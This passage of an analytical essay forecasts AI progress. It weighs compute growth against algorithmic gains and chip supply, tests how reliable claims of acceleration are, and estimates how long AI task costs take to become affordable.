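| 2-fold | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5-fold | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The two parts add up to the observed 0.55 if compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues don't give that growth rate, but it is close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. If compute only doubled each year, progress would slow by about a quarter.

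Capability rises in a straight line only if compute keeps growing exponentially. Suppose a developer added 3.5 units of compute every year, going from 1 to 4.5, 8, 11.5 and 15. Compute would contribute 0.25 units of capability in the first year, 0.10 in the second, 0.06 in the third and 0.04 in the fourth. To keep the contribution at 0.25 every year, the developer would need 4.5, 20, 91 and 410 units of compute.

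The split between compute and algorithms is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from all models with known training compute instead of three Llama families, algorithms accounted for only 0.21 units a year at the frontier. When they compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, the median gain was about 0.4, but individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. If algorithms contribute between 0.21 and 0.4 of the 0.55 units, total progress would fall to between 0.37 and 0.47 units a year if compute growth slowed to twofold.

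Even the lower figure could be too high, because it is based on the assumption that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of how much compute is available. Developers need chips to run the experiments that test new methods, so a shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since the data include no sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

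Chip sales don't measure the size of training runs, because many companies share the chips and also use them for experiments and for serving customers. Training runs can grow faster than the total chip supply by using a larger share of the chips or lasting longer, but not indefinitely. If runs grow fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, their share or their duration has to double every year, unless they use the chips more efficiently. Runs that started with 1 percent of the world's chips and relied on a growing share alone would need all of them in less than seven years. If training compute eventually grew only as fast as chip supply does now, the formula would give 0.45 units a year.

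Forecasts of how much work AI agents will do need to use growth in the capacity to run agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based on computing capacity would therefore underestimate how many more agents companies could run.

Ho and colleagues say AI-assisted research could speed up their trend. Algorithms would have to improve only about 46 percent faster to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4.5-fold to twofold. If they improved twice as fast, total progress would be about 0.71 units a year even with the slower compute growth. But AI systems may produce ideas faster than developers can test them. If experiments are already the bottleneck, more ideas will mostly lengthen the queue for chips. A forecaster can calculate results with and without a research speedup, since the historical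 trend alone can't show how likely one is.

### Claims of acceleration

A forecast also depends on which part of the past the forecaster extends. Ho and colleagues found rates of 0.35 units a year before the break in April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Over three years, these rates add 1.1 and 2.1 units, compared with 1.65 at the average rate. When these gains are converted to time horizons, a forecaster who uses the faster rate would predict tasks nearly five times as long in three years as one who uses the average.

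METR's original trend has a similar break. The doubling time for task length may have fallen from about seven months to four in 2024, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast, compared with 1.95 times on the capability scale. The agreement is some evidence of a real change, because METR bases task difficulty on human working time rather than benchmark scores. But it is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, since both trends include many of the same models.

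Ho and colleagues counted only a twofold increase or more as an acceleration, so the break in April 2024 narrowly missed their threshold. They also tested the method on simulated data. When the data included a real doubling of the pace and moderate noise, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably partly because the method selects whichever break date fits best, which creates many chances for a run of good models to look like a change of pace.

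Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has accelerated, and suppose the method catches every real acceleration. In 100 such situations, it would report the 20 real accelerations and about 30 false ones. A report of acceleration should therefore raise the forecaster's estimate from 20 percent to only about 40 percent.

The estimated date is uncertain too. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the supposed break. If they caused the acceleration, the method dated it too early. Otherwise, a forecaster needs to know the cause before assuming that the faster pace will last.

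Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 points, more than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. One or two models above a trend line are weak evidence of another acceleration, especially when the method that would be used to detect it produces so many false alarms. Comparing 174 with Astra's 166 is also risky, because the revision Barry describes came between the two results. Tim H's objection about perfect scores matters most for the strongest models, which determine whether the frontier seems to be speeding up.

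A stronger test would fix the suspected break date now and use only models released later to check whether the faster pace continues. It would take longer, but nobody could choose the date to fit the results.

### From possible to affordable

Once AI can do a task at all, a buyer may still have to wait until the price falls. If the price falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = ln(first cost / affordable cost) / ln(yearly price fall)

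The web application in Denain's reply to Ord costs $50,000 when AI can first build it. A buyer with $500 has to wait for the price to fall 100-fold. That takes 2.9 years if the price falls fivefold a year and 2.0 years if it falls tenfold, the two ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. At the average 13-fold annual decline that Roodman found, it takes 1.8 years.

An error in the initial cost can matter less than an error in the rate at which costs fall. If costs fall tenfold a year and the application cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the wait would be three years instead of two. But the 90 percent interval for the fall in costs on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year, which would make the wait for the $50,000 application anywhere from 1.9 to 5.3 years.

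A capability also gets cheaper more slowly as it ages. In Roodman and Bye's data, the rate drops from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the logarithm of this yearly factor declines steadily over those two years, a new capability becomes 100 times cheaper in about 1.4 years. For a two-year-old capability, another hundredfold fall would take about three years at 4.7-fold a year, or longer if the decline keeps slowing.

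These rates apply only to costs that fall with the price of computation. If the buyer needs $400 of the $500 budget to pay someone to check the application, the AI's cost has to fall to $100, and the wait rises from 2.0 to 2.7 years if that cost falls tenfold each year. If checking costs more than $500, the buyer can't afford the application however cheap the model becomes.

The rates are also a poor guide to tasks very unlike those researchers measured. Most of the price data come from exam questions, puzzles and small software repairs, while building a complex application may take an agent days. Small models might learn to do the measured tasks long before they can complete a project that long, so the project's price could fall much more slowly.

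Prices can also stop falling for financial reasons. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Those losses are unlikely to explain most of the past decline, because hosts of open-weight models compete with one another. But if investors now cover part of the cost of the most capable models and later stop, those models could become more expensive for a while even as the technology improves.
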